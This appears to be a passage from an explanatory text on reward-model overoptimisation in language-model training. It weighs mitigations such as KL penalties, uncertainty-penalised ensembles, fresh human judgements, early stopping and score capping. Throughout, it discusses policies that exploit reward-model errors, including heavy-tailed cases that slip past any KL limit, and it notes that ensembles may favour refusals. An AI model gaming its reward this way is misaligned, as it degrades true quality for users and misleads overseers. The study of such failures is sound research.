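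| Lower the scores of uncertain replies | Estimated uncertainty is higher where errors are larger | An interval scale, with the uncertainty in the same unit |
| Collect fresh judgements on the selected replies | People notice what is wrong with them | Order, if people only compare the winner with other replies |
| Stop at "good enough" | Enough replies above the threshold are truly acceptable | A threshold with a fixed meaning |

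The reference policy is usually the language model before optimisation. A developer can stay close to it by keeping n small in best-of-n sampling, which uses only the ranking of replies, or by maximising the average score minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. With this penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of one reply over another by e^(gap/λ), where the gap is the difference between their scores. If λ is 1 and the gap is 2, the odds are multiplied by 7.4. If recalibration shrinks the gap to 1.1, they are multiplied by only 3, so the developer has to reset λ to keep the same effect. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty worked like stopping optimisation early and gave no better gold score at the same KL divergence.

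A KL limit can fail to restrain a policy when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the reference policy has a 1/x³ chance of scoring above x, so it scores above 1,000 once in a billion replies. A policy that produces such scores 1% of the time raises the average score by more than 10, with a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 replies also raises the average by more than 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, policies like these exist under any KL limit above zero, although training may not find them.

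One way to lower uncertain scores is to subtract one standard deviation from each. A reply that scores 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5 then ranks below one that scores 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recommends using several reward models, partly because training a larger one isn't always feasible. But if the uncertainty estimate comes from disagreement between models, it misses the errors they share. The method could also favour refusals, if refusals resemble each other and the models therefore agree about them.

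Fresh judgements correct selection error because their errors played no part in choosing the winning reply. If a pharmacist judges that reply without seeing its score, her judgements will average the true 1.77 instead of 3.55. Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh judgements in several rounds. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add βd ln k to the final gold score, if α and β stayed the same in every round. Retraining would help with unfamiliar replies but not with ordinary selection error. It also works only if people notice the faults, and annotators who missed wrong doses the first time will probably miss them again.

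Stopping at "good enough" could mean sending the first reply that scores at least 2. In the normal case, this takes about 13 replies on average instead of 100. The selected replies have an average score of 2.64 and an average true value of 1.32, and fewer than one in five has a true value of 2 or more. The developer would have to wait for a score of 4 to expect a true value of 2. Stopping early therefore lowers the expected true value when very large errors are rare. It is more useful when a longer search would mostly find enormous errors or unfamiliar replies.

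A developer can also cap the scores, so that a reply gains nothing by scoring above the limit. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can backfire when the true values have heavy tails. For example, a stock-trading system trained on capped profits and losses is penalised no more for a huge loss than for a loss at the cap.
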